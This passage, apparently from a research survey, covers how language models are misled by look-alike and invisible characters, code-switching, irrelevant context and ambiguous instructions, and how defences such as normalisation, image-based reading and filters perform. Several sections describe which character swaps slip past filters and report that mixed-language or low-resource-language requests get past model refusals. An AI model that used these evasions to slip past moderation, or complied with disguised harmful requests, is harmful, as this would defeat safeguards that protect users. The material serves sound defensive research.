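The simplest defence is to convert text to a standard form before the model receives it. Unicode defines several such forms because some characters have more than one valid encoding. The letter Å can be one code or an A followed by a separate ring. One form, NFKC, merges these encodings, along with compatibility variants, which are styled or older versions of a character. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on a tool for comparing transcriptions, shows that NFKC turns the Gothic-style T used in mathematics into an ordinary T.

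Unicode NFKC normalization does not change the Cyrillic a, because it is a different letter that looks like the Latin one. In Creanga and Dinu's test, NFKC had no effect, and 41% of the altered texts still escaped detection. When they used a table of common look-alikes to replace each one with its Latin counterpart, only 2% escaped.

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, measured the same gap across 40 language varieties. Their subject is a type of watermark that marks a text by swapping some characters for look-alikes, but an attacker can use the same characters. NFKC removed 96% of the compatibility variants and kept 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts. To compare languages, they calculated how much information the swaps could hide:

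capacity = Σ p(c) · log₂ k(c), summed over all characters c.

Here p(c) is how often character c occurs, and k(c) is the number of forms it can take, including the original. A character with four interchangeable forms can hide 2 bits. English text can hide 4.78 bits per character.

Another defence is to flag any word that mixes scripts, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. This left 94–98% of the capacity for hidden changes in text written in Latin, Arabic or Chinese characters, because most of the swaps available in English are variants within the Latin script. It removed about a third of the capacity in the scripts of South and South-East Asia, where look-alikes tend to come from closely related scripts. These figures don't measure how much the changes would harm a model. They do show that NFKC and mixed-script detection catch largely different characters, so a filter needs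 both.

Applying all of Unicode's defences together erased the watermark in all 40 varieties. This was almost guaranteed because the watermark and the defences used the same Unicode tables. A look-alike missing from those tables would survive, and the hand-made list of confusable characters has few entries for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts.

### What cleaning costs

All of these defences can damage ordinary text. NFKC turns 10² into 102. The table that fixed the English detector would replace genuine Cyrillic letters in Russian text. A service that handles both languages can use the table to make a second copy for checking, but it should translate or answer from the original.

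Removing invisible characters also causes problems. Two of them, the joiners, control how letters connect in Arabic and several Indian scripts, so deleting them can change how a word looks. In 22 of the 40 varieties that Nemecek and colleagues studied, ordinary text already contained some of the invisible characters that a watermark would insert. Language models also produce unusual characters. In 2025, people thought the odd spaces in answers from two OpenAI models were a secret watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

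A rule against mixed scripts would raise false alarms mostly for multilingual users who mix scripts every day. Japanese writers routinely put Latin letters in Japanese sentences, and the stricter of the two settings in the study removes those letters. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as a sign of harm, since dialect spellings, creative typography and mixed scripts are usually innocent.

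### Reading the shape

Another approach is to give the model the text as the reader sees it. Boucher and colleagues drew each altered sentence as an image, used text-recognition software to read it back, and translated the result. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But the recognition software made mistakes, and the quality score for translations of unaltered sentences fell by 6.2%.

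Some newer models skip the conversion back to text and work directly from images of the letters. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) argues that a disguised word yields different tokens but nearly the same picture, so a model that reads pictures should make nearly the same prediction.

The cleanest test of this idea uses a system that listens for a keyword the user has typed. In *PIXEL-KWS*, Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) built two versions that differ only in how they first read the keyword. One looks up each character's code, and the other draws the character as a 16-by-16-pixel image. They then replaced letters with look-alikes wherever they had one, which changed about two thirds of all characters. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms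 are equally common. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the system reads the keyword | Easy pairs, normal letters | Easy pairs, look-alikes | Hard pairs, normal letters | Hard pairs, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 0.43% | 25.68% | 9.55% | 40.85% |
| Drawn shapes | 0.41% | 2.65% | 9.57% | 20.81% |

Drawing the letters did not hurt performance on normal keywords and prevented most of the damage, though the error rate on hard pairs still doubled. The advantage was much smaller when digits replaced letters, because a 3 looks only roughly like an E.

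Language models that read text as images show a similar pattern. *MIXAR* (2026) reports that such models kept 54–83% of their accuracy when look-alike characters replaced a tenth of the letters, compared with 26–56% for models that use tokens. All of these models are small, and even those that read images lost considerable accuracy to changes that barely alter the image. The paper acknowledges that image models have adversarial examples too. However, an attacker who can submit only characters has less freedom than one who can adjust pixels, because the system's font determines the image the model receives.

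Many large models already accept images, so a moderator could show them a picture of a suspicious message. Wang and colleagues tried this with the ten of their 12 models that accept images. For characters built from foreign shapes, the models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions with images, compared with 76.2% for all 12 models reading text. For characters split into parts, they kept 78.1% with images, compared with 83.6% with text. A foreign shape can look almost like the part it replaces, so the difference barely shows in a picture. A split character looks different even in a picture, and the model still has to work out which pieces belong together.

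## Do mixed languages mislead language models?

Code-switching means moving between languages within one text or conversation. It is ordinary in multilingual communities, and people who do it usually aren't disguising anything. A Hindi speaker might text a colleague "meeting cancel ho gayi", meaning that the meeting got cancelled. Hindi is the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar, and English is the embedded language because it supplies the words "meeting" and "cancel". Speakers tend to switch where the word order suits both languages, as Gupta and colleagues explain, and they avoid switching between a root and its ending.

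A bilingual reader would understand a mixed-language message the same way as its single-language version. If a model understands the single-language version but misreads the mixed one, the mistake resembles those that adversarial examples cause, except that nobody altered the message to cause it. Most tests of code-switching measure average accuracy on mixed text rather than searching for the most damaging mixture, so they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could find.

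### Foreign nouns in English, and English nouns elsewhere

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on three standard tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering exam questions on many subjects, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They mixed other languages into the English text in two ways. The first replaced nouns with their Arabic, German, French or Chinese equivalents only where the sentence stayed grammatical. The second replaced about 20% of the words at random.

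With Arabic or German nouns, the average accuracy of Llama 70B fell from 0.70 to 0.66. Across all the models and languages, replacing nouns lowered accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and replacing random words lowered it by 5.0. Mohamed and colleagues had expected random replacement to do more harm because it produces sentences unlike anything people write. The comparison isn't exact, since the two methods may replace different numbers of words and nouns carry much of a question's content, but broken grammar doesn't seem to be the main problem.

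They then put English nouns into text in the other languages, and accuracy usually rose or stayed the same. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and other language | English alone | English with the other language's nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
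| Qwen 72B, Arabic | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B, German | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Mistral 7B performs poorly in Arabic, and putting the nouns in English raised its accuracy from 0.35 to 0.48, more than half of the way to its score in plain English. Calling that an attack makes little sense. A filter that blocked mixed text, or translated every English word back into Arabic, would have made this model worse. On both mixtures of Arabic and English, all eight models scored between their plain Arabic and plain English results. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on how much of the text is in a language the model handles well.

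The last row differs because Qwen 72B, which handles French almost as well as English, scored three or four points lower on English with French nouns than on either language alone. That drop seems to come from the mixing itself. A drop of that size is easy to miss in weaker models, where the difference between the languages is much larger.

Telling the models that the text was mixed had inconsistent effects. On English with Chinese nouns, Qwen 72B's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, above its score in plain English, while Llama 70B's fell from 0.67 to 0.50. The plain English test did not include this instruction, so the extra wording may have changed how the models answered for reasons unrelated to language.

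### Separating the mixture from the language

Many studies compare mixed text only with English, which makes mixing look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing it with matched text in a single language, and the choice of that language matters. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Llama-3.1 gave faithful answers (ones without invented content) 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in a mixture of the two. A researcher who compared the mixture only with English would have attributed the 62-point drop to mixing, but the model did just as badly in plain Hindi.

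Mixed-language questions can also be nearly as easy for a model as English ones. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of 1,451 papers, describes a study in which accuracy on questions in Indian languages was up to about 50 points lower than in English, while accuracy on mixed versions was within about 5 points of English. Asking the model to rewrite a question in mixed form before answering also helped. The choice of which words to put in English may matter, because if they name the thing the question is about, the model can draw on facts it learned from English text.

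In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) mixed English with 12 other languages in a set of hard factual questions. GPT-4.1, the best of the 11 models, scored 40.1 out of 100 on the English questions and 36.8 on the mixed ones, and the models lost an average of about 11% of their English score. GPT-4.1 scored 38.5 when the other language was Indonesian and 33.6 when it was Toba Batak, a much smaller language of Sumatra. But native speakers gave the Toba Batak questions only about 2.7 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of the wrong answers may be due to flawed questions.

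Winata and colleagues measured how heavily each sentence mixed its languages with an index:

mixing = (N − m + s) / N

Here N is the number of words, m is the number in the sentence's most common language, and s is the number of switches. "Meeting cancel ho gayi" has four words, two in each language, and one switch, so it scores (4 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A sentence in one language scores 0. Heavier mixing went with slightly better answers, possibly because many of the most heavily mixed questions kept English grammar. The index therefore doesn't behave like a perturbation budget for mixed text.

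English grammar also made the questions less natural. Native speakers rated the naturalness of mixtures built on English grammar 2.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.88 for those built on the other language's grammar. The models scored slightly higher on the less natural mixtures, averaging 14.9 compared with 14.4. A benchmark of artificial mixtures could therefore make models look slightly better at code-switching than they are with real speakers. The difference is small, though, and Mazumder and Anil cite a study in which larger models preferred natural switches to artificial ones.

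People who mix Hindi, Marathi or Urdu with English often type the whole message in Latin letters. This lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score on Marathi from 23.1 to 18.4 points, but Llama 3.3 did slightly better with Latin letters in all four Indian languages that the researchers tested both ways.

The models that wrote out their reasoning did so in English even when most of the question was in another language. Questions that mixed languages led to more unsupported claims and unjustified conclusions. The reasoning may start from a bad translation, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

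### Larger models

*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 61 languages, then on questions whose parts were in different languages, with the instructions in English, for example, the question in Thai and the answer choices in Greek. Small models often scored higher on these mixed questions than their average across the separate languages, probably because some of each question was in English. As models got larger, their scores on mixed questions fell further behind their single-language average.

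This fits the results for Qwen 72B in French. A model that reads both languages well gains little from a few English words, so any harm from switching between them becomes visible. But people don't write exam questions in three languages, and most of the models tested had not yet had instruction training. The result shows that a model can learn more languages without learning to combine them, but not how much an ordinary bilingual user would notice.

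None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. The strongest model Winata and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. They used the newer GPT-5.2 only to write the mixed-language questions.

### Weaker refusals

Safety training relies heavily on English, so mismatched generalisation is likely to affect refusals in other languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that refusals weaken both in text that mixes languages and in languages with little training data.

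Older models show the largest effects. In a 2023 study, harmful requests in less-resourced languages got past GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in well-resourced ones. Requests that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5 67% of the time and GPT-4 40% of the time. The review gives no matching rates for unmixed requests, so we can't tell from these two figures how much the mixing added. Mazumder and Anil cite a 2025 study in which the success rate rose from 9% for requests in one language to 69% for mixed ones. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone no longer worked well.

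Those figures come from deliberate attacks, but weak safeguards also affect ordinary users. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test in Hausa, a major West African language, in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B described toxic local products as safe for people. They also point out that code-switching is normal in many African communities. A safeguard that works only in plain English therefore protects these users less.

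Government AI institutes found smaller differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and several other places tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Every language came within about 10–15% of English.

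English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain these results.

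The exercise and the earlier studies aren't directly comparable. The institutes counted acceptable answers to a fixed set of questions, some of them harmless, whereas the earlier studies counted successful attacks. The institutes also ran most tests only once and tested languages separately instead of deliberately mixing them, although some translated questions kept English names.

### Bad translations and bad graders

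A poor translation could make a model look unsafe if it garbled the request or changed its meaning. In the joint exercise, for example, Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers, and one question about copying a poem no longer described an offence because the copyright had expired in Canada. But more than 80% of the disagreements between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers, not from differences between the people judging them.

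Bad translation can also hide failures. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports that measured failures in isiXhosa and isiZulu rose by around 30% when human translators replaced machine translation. The translators may have improved the requests in other ways too, but the result does not support the idea that poor translation had inflated the original failure rate.

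For ordinary tasks, Han and colleagues checked their machine translations against human ones. On 100 questions in each of nine languages, human raters gave the two kinds almost the same score for meaning, 4.71 and 4.74 out of 5. All nine are widely written languages, such as Spanish and Japanese, so this check is only weak evidence of translation quality in the languages where translation is most likely to fail.

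Automated graders have a similar problem. In the joint exercise, a language model grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. English was not one of the six languages with disagreement above 5%. The grader's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. This makes a model look safer than it is, so automated grading would probably have hidden some of the gap between English and other languages. The institutes' published safety scores avoid this error because they use the human judgements.

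Graders can also err the other way. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in poorly supported languages can fail to distinguish unsafe answers from basic failures of grammar. The joint exercise found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the institutes added a separate label for answers that could not sensibly be scored. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and human ones was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements were over borderline answers.

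Testers have started to correct for these problems. The follow-up to the joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two automated graders and more detailed human notes. *Command A* (2025), a developer's report on its own model, describes how native speakers corrected machine-translated test questions. For some languages, the developer also translated the answers into English before grading them, because that had worked better in a trial.

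### What more training recovers

Arabic nouns cut Llama 8B's accuracy by 11 points. Mohamed and colleagues then trained the model on about 14,600 examples of mixed text, which recovered about 4 of those points. The examples taught the model to write mixed sentences, not to answer questions about them, so training closer to the task might recover more. Mazumder and Anil found few direct tests of how training on mixed text affects a model's other abilities. In those tests, performance improved in the weaker languages without any loss in the stronger ones.

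How much training improves refusals depends on whether the model already understands the language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal activity of models given harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases, the models showed less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English. The paper suggests that the models represent the meaning of the request but don't connect it to refusal. Its evidence that they represent the meaning is that literal and locally adapted versions of a request produced very similar internal patterns, but this doesn't prove that the models understood either version. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite a study that found a shared refusal pattern across languages, so the weak signal may be specific to certain languages or models.

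A modest amount of safety training might be enough in a language the model already understands, but safety training has little to build on in a language it doesn't. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites a finding that training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20% in less-resourced ones. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the same earlier study found that safety training helps mainly in languages well covered in pretraining.

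Separate filters can help without retraining the main model. LionGuard 2, a filter trained on the mixed English of Singapore, did better than commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its developers found that training it on simply translated data made it worse. Another study got better results for most less-resourced languages by translating messages into English before checking them. This is much like converting look-alike letters to a standard form and has a similar weakness, because translation can remove the local meaning that makes a message harmful.

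Extra training can also make a model easier to attack. One team trained models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini in several languages, which raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points until the team removed the ambiguous examples. In another study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, training a model on a new language weakened its refusals even though all the training text was harmless. A developer who adds Hausa to a model therefore needs to retest its refusals in Hausa and in the languages it already handled.

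## Do distracting context and ambiguous instructions mislead language models?

Real requests often contain more information than the task needs, or less. Someone might paste in a long email thread when only one line matters, or ask for a change without naming the file. Material that is irrelevant to the task is called a distractor. Because a distractor doesn't change the right answer, an error that appears only when one is present is much like an adversarial example. Errors on incomplete instructions are harder to judge, because people may disagree about what the right answer is.

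### One irrelevant sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, extended adversarial examples from images to reading tests by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph included the fact that John Elway had won that game at 38. They added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a leading system of the time changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

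They scored 16 systems by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when they used the most damaging of up to five sentences for each question. With a single sentence chosen at random, it fell to about 47, while people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. When they searched for the most damaging string of ten words, grammatical or not, the average for four of the systems fell to 6.7.

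Jia and Liang pointed out that these errors are the opposite of the image classifier's error on the panda. The classifier changed its answer because of a meaningless change to the image, while the reading systems missed a difference that mattered and treated "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as the game in the question.

Language models later made similar mistakes in arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, in many variations. Working step by step, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. The size of the number in the added sentence made little difference.

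Only 6% of the problems were answered correctly regardless of which distracting sentence the researchers added. This figure is the counterpart of robust accuracy in images, and it is far below the average of 72.4%. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised the average to 88.1% but the stricter figure only to 30%. The drop from 95.0% is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their methods could already solve, and some of those would have gone wrong after almost any change of wording.

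The best-known problem of this kind is about kiwis. A boy picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. How many does he have? Sunday's crop is 88, so the total is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

When a math problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. The much weaker Llama 3 8B made the same mistake. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses like this to a whole set of problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause didn't help most of the models they examined. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training,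 where every number in a problem usually matters, instead of reasoning.

### When is a sentence irrelevant?

That conclusion depends on the added clauses being irrelevant, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many such clauses are not. The original altered problems are unpublished, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. In a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then labelled only 117 of the clauses irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0–2 percentage points, no more than would be expected by chance.

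One of the rejected clauses mentioned that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. His point total should reflect that change, so a model that accounts for it gives a better answer than the answer key does.

The sorting wasn't always so clear. GPT-5.5 kept a clause about days off in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's sale price, although both describe past facts that the question doesn't ask about. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the same clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two models' agreement beyond chance was only 0.32 out of a possible 1.

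Sorting by a language model could also remove the examples that cause real errors, because a model that is misled by a clause may well label it ambiguous. The fall in accuracy was also close to zero on the larger set that Opus kept, which is somewhat reassuring. But with 117 questions and an accuracy around 95%, the uncertainty is about four points either way, so there could still be a small effect.

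Ambiguity doesn't explain every error from 2024 either. In one problem from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a customer buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but the model o1-preview wrongly took 10% off and answered $261.90. Newer models seem to have largely stopped making this kind of mistake in school arithmetic, and most of the remaining errors there involve questions where the writer's meaning is unclear.

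### Reasoning models and look-alike text

School arithmetic is now too easy to show much about current models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 11 harder tests. They presented each question alone, with a random document, with someone else's chat history, or with text a language model had written to resemble the question. The table gives some scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven on the unaltered questions.

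| Test | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop, using tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Random documents lowered scores by a few points on each of these tests. Look-alike text lowered scores drastically when the answer had to come from documents. In mathematics it did no more harm than random text, perhaps because a model can check a calculation but has no independent way to check a document. The unrelated chat did the most harm in the customer-service test, which is itself a conversation. The paper's results show that look-alike text caused the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on social bias, although its prose attributes the fall to random content.

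The paper's headline result is a fall of up to 80% in average score. That figure is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is so high in large part because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. This model's customer-service score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores still fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

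It is also debatable whether look-alike text counts as a distractor. Jia and Liang had people check that their added sentences did not contradict the right answer. Lee and colleagues checked that the added text gave no help, a weaker condition. If an invented document plausibly answers the question, a model that accepts that answer has been misinformed rather than distracted, and a person might accept it too.

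Training can reduce the damage, depending on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered a small Qwen model's average score on look-alike text from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers instead raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful material raised it to 33.4. In arithmetic, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on strong distractors helped even with problems unlike those in the training set.

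### The first few misleading passages

A system that searches the web for an answer may give the model a hundred thousand tokens of text, and some of it will be on the right topic but useless. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured what happens as the share of such passages grows. They kept the input at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, with one passage containing the answer. The rest was harmless filler and misleading passages. They retrieved the misleading passages from Wikipedia for their similarity to the question and checked that none contained the answer. They then shuffled all the text, so the passage with the answer appeared at a random position.

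In one of the tests, the first 10% of misleading passages caused 58% of the total loss for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with the 10% they would have caused if every passage did equal harm. The pattern held for most combinations of model and question set, including with an 80-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues explain this by the way a model divides its attention. Attention is a set of weights that add up to 1, so whatever one passage gains, the others lose. If p is the misleading share of the distractors, the needed passage receives

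1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c).

Here a is the distractors' pull if all of them were filler, b is their pull if all were misleading, and c is the pull of everything else, such as the instructions. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that look up facts, b was about 340 times a. When the distractors outweigh everything else, raising p from 0 to 0.1 divides the attention on the needed passage by about 35, while raising p from 0.1 to 1 divides that attention by only another 10.

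The formula fits the shape of the curve, but accuracy falls much less steeply than attention does. Sharpening the model's attention should have raised accuracy, because the needed passage still attracted the most attention, but accuracy fell when the researchers tried it. They think the change disrupted a model that had learned to work with the usual setting. That is plausible, but the attention explanation still has no successful intervention to support it.

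In practice, therefore, removing only some of the misleading passages does little. Another experiment cut the input from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing either only misleading passages or only random ones. Down to 47,000 tokens, it made no difference which kind was removed. Removing the misleading ones helped more only when hardly any of them were left.

### Length without distraction

Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from shortening the input. But shortening it also removed distractors, and in their formula a and b both grow with the amount of distracting text. To test the effect of length alone, an experiment has to add text that can't distract.

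In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. With up to 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, as many as without the filler. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%, so it was failing to use information it could find.

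The first filler consisted of essays, which might have been distracting, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces and then hid the filler from the model's attention altogether. The model now worked from the same words as in the short version, with only the distance between the facts and the question changed. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school arithmetic and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming tasks.

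When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces first and kept the facts right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%, so distance wasn't the whole cause either. They link the problem to training, which may leave a model less trained on text far along in an input. That would make it a gap in training coverage, like the ones that rare languages and encodings expose.

The large models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy on the arithmetic fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, while Gemini 2.0's rose. Weaker models did much better when Du and colleagues had them copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on arithmetic problems with 26,000 tokens of essays. This method only works if the model can find the facts.

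Earlier research found that models use information at the beginning and end of an input better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Du and colleagues avoided this effect by placing the needed fact only at the beginning or end, so the losses they measured are in addition to any that a middle position would cause.

### Shakespeare before a mathematics problem

Reasoning models might be able to ignore irrelevant text, since they can write out that it is irrelevant and move on. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, presented either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

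| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

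The models dismissed the plays, usually in a brief remark. The researchers read the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found no sign that Shakespeare had confused it. It did less checking, however. On an easier set of problems, it reached its first candidate answer after 12.4% fewer tokens than usual, but its reasoning after that answer was 36.1% shorter.

To test whether the added text itself caused this, they cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue from the same point with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. The model stopped reasoning in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference.

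Models sometimes check their work less and lose little accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens when another problem came earlier in the conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% when text from Shakespeare came first. In a closer look at 30 of the mathematics problems, the losses were concentrated on the medium and hard ones, where checking is more likely to catch an error.

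### Telling the causes apart

Irrelevant content, length and position usually change together, and only some of these experiments separate them.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, mixing passages | Share of misleading passages | Total length; positions random throughout |
| Gao and colleagues, shortening the input in proportion | Length and number of misleading passages | Share of misleading passages |
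| Du and colleagues, hidden filler | Distance from the facts to the question | All the text the model could use |
| Du and colleagues, blank spaces before the facts | Length | Facts next to the question; nothing misleading |
| Rodionov and colleagues, Shakespeare | Length and irrelevant content | The problem, always at the end |
| Lee and colleagues, four versions | Kind of added text, and length | The question |

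Misleading content clearly hurts language models' performance at a fixed input length, and so does making the input longer with almost no added content. The evidence on length alone is weaker for today's purposes, because it comes mainly from two small models and uses hidden filler, which no user would ever create. The Shakespeare test is closer to ordinary use and includes newer models, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the plays. Refusals can also become less reliable in very long inputs.

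### Instructions with two fair readings

Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two days." In ordinary English, "forward" can mean earlier or later, so some people expect the meeting on Monday and others expect it on Friday.

The definition of an adversarial example compares the model's answer with a correct one, and an ambiguous instruction has no single correct answer. A looser definition could accept several answers, so that Monday and Friday both pass and only something like Thursday counts as an error. But it would also pass a model that silently picks Friday when its user meant Monday, which is the failure that matters in practice.

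The better response is often a question. Let q be the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of acting on the wrong one and k the cost of asking. Guessing costs (1 − q) × L on average, so a question is worth asking when

(1 − q) × L > k.

If 70% of users mean Monday and a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, guessing Monday wastes nine minutes on average. Asking takes one minute, so the assistant should ask. If the user wants a limerick and hasn't said how rude it should be, the assistant should just write one.

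To follow this rule, a model first has to notice that there are two readings. Models were poor at this in 2023. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, published that year, Liu, Wu and colleagues asked models to spell out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 90% of those in the test's answer key.

Extra context often resolves an ambiguity, so it is odd to call all of it distracting. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top guesses were "love" and "football", both good endings. When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, the top guesses changed to "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence showed what kind of answer the writer wanted, even though it didn't mention Argentina. Unrelated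 or random text, by contrast, slightly lowered the score of the right answer in all but one of the models.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Many instructions start out incomplete, and the user fills in the details as the conversation goes on. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving a model one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. They tended to guess at the missing details early on and then, according to Rodionov and colleagues' summary, rely too much on those wrong assumptions.

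Rodionov and colleagues also ran multi-turn conversations, but each turn contained a complete and separate problem. On the Olympiad problems, accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 7.5 points. This suggests that multiple turns do limited harm in themselves, although the comparison with the other study is rough because the models and tasks differ. Most of the damage in that study probably came from models answering before they had all the information.

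A model could avoid this by asking a question before answering, if it knew what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models know what to ask by giving them problems with one missing fact and a choice of questions. The best models did well on school arithmetic but picked the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose wrongly even on problems they could solve when given the missing fact, which suggests that identifying what is missing from a problem is a different skill from solving it.

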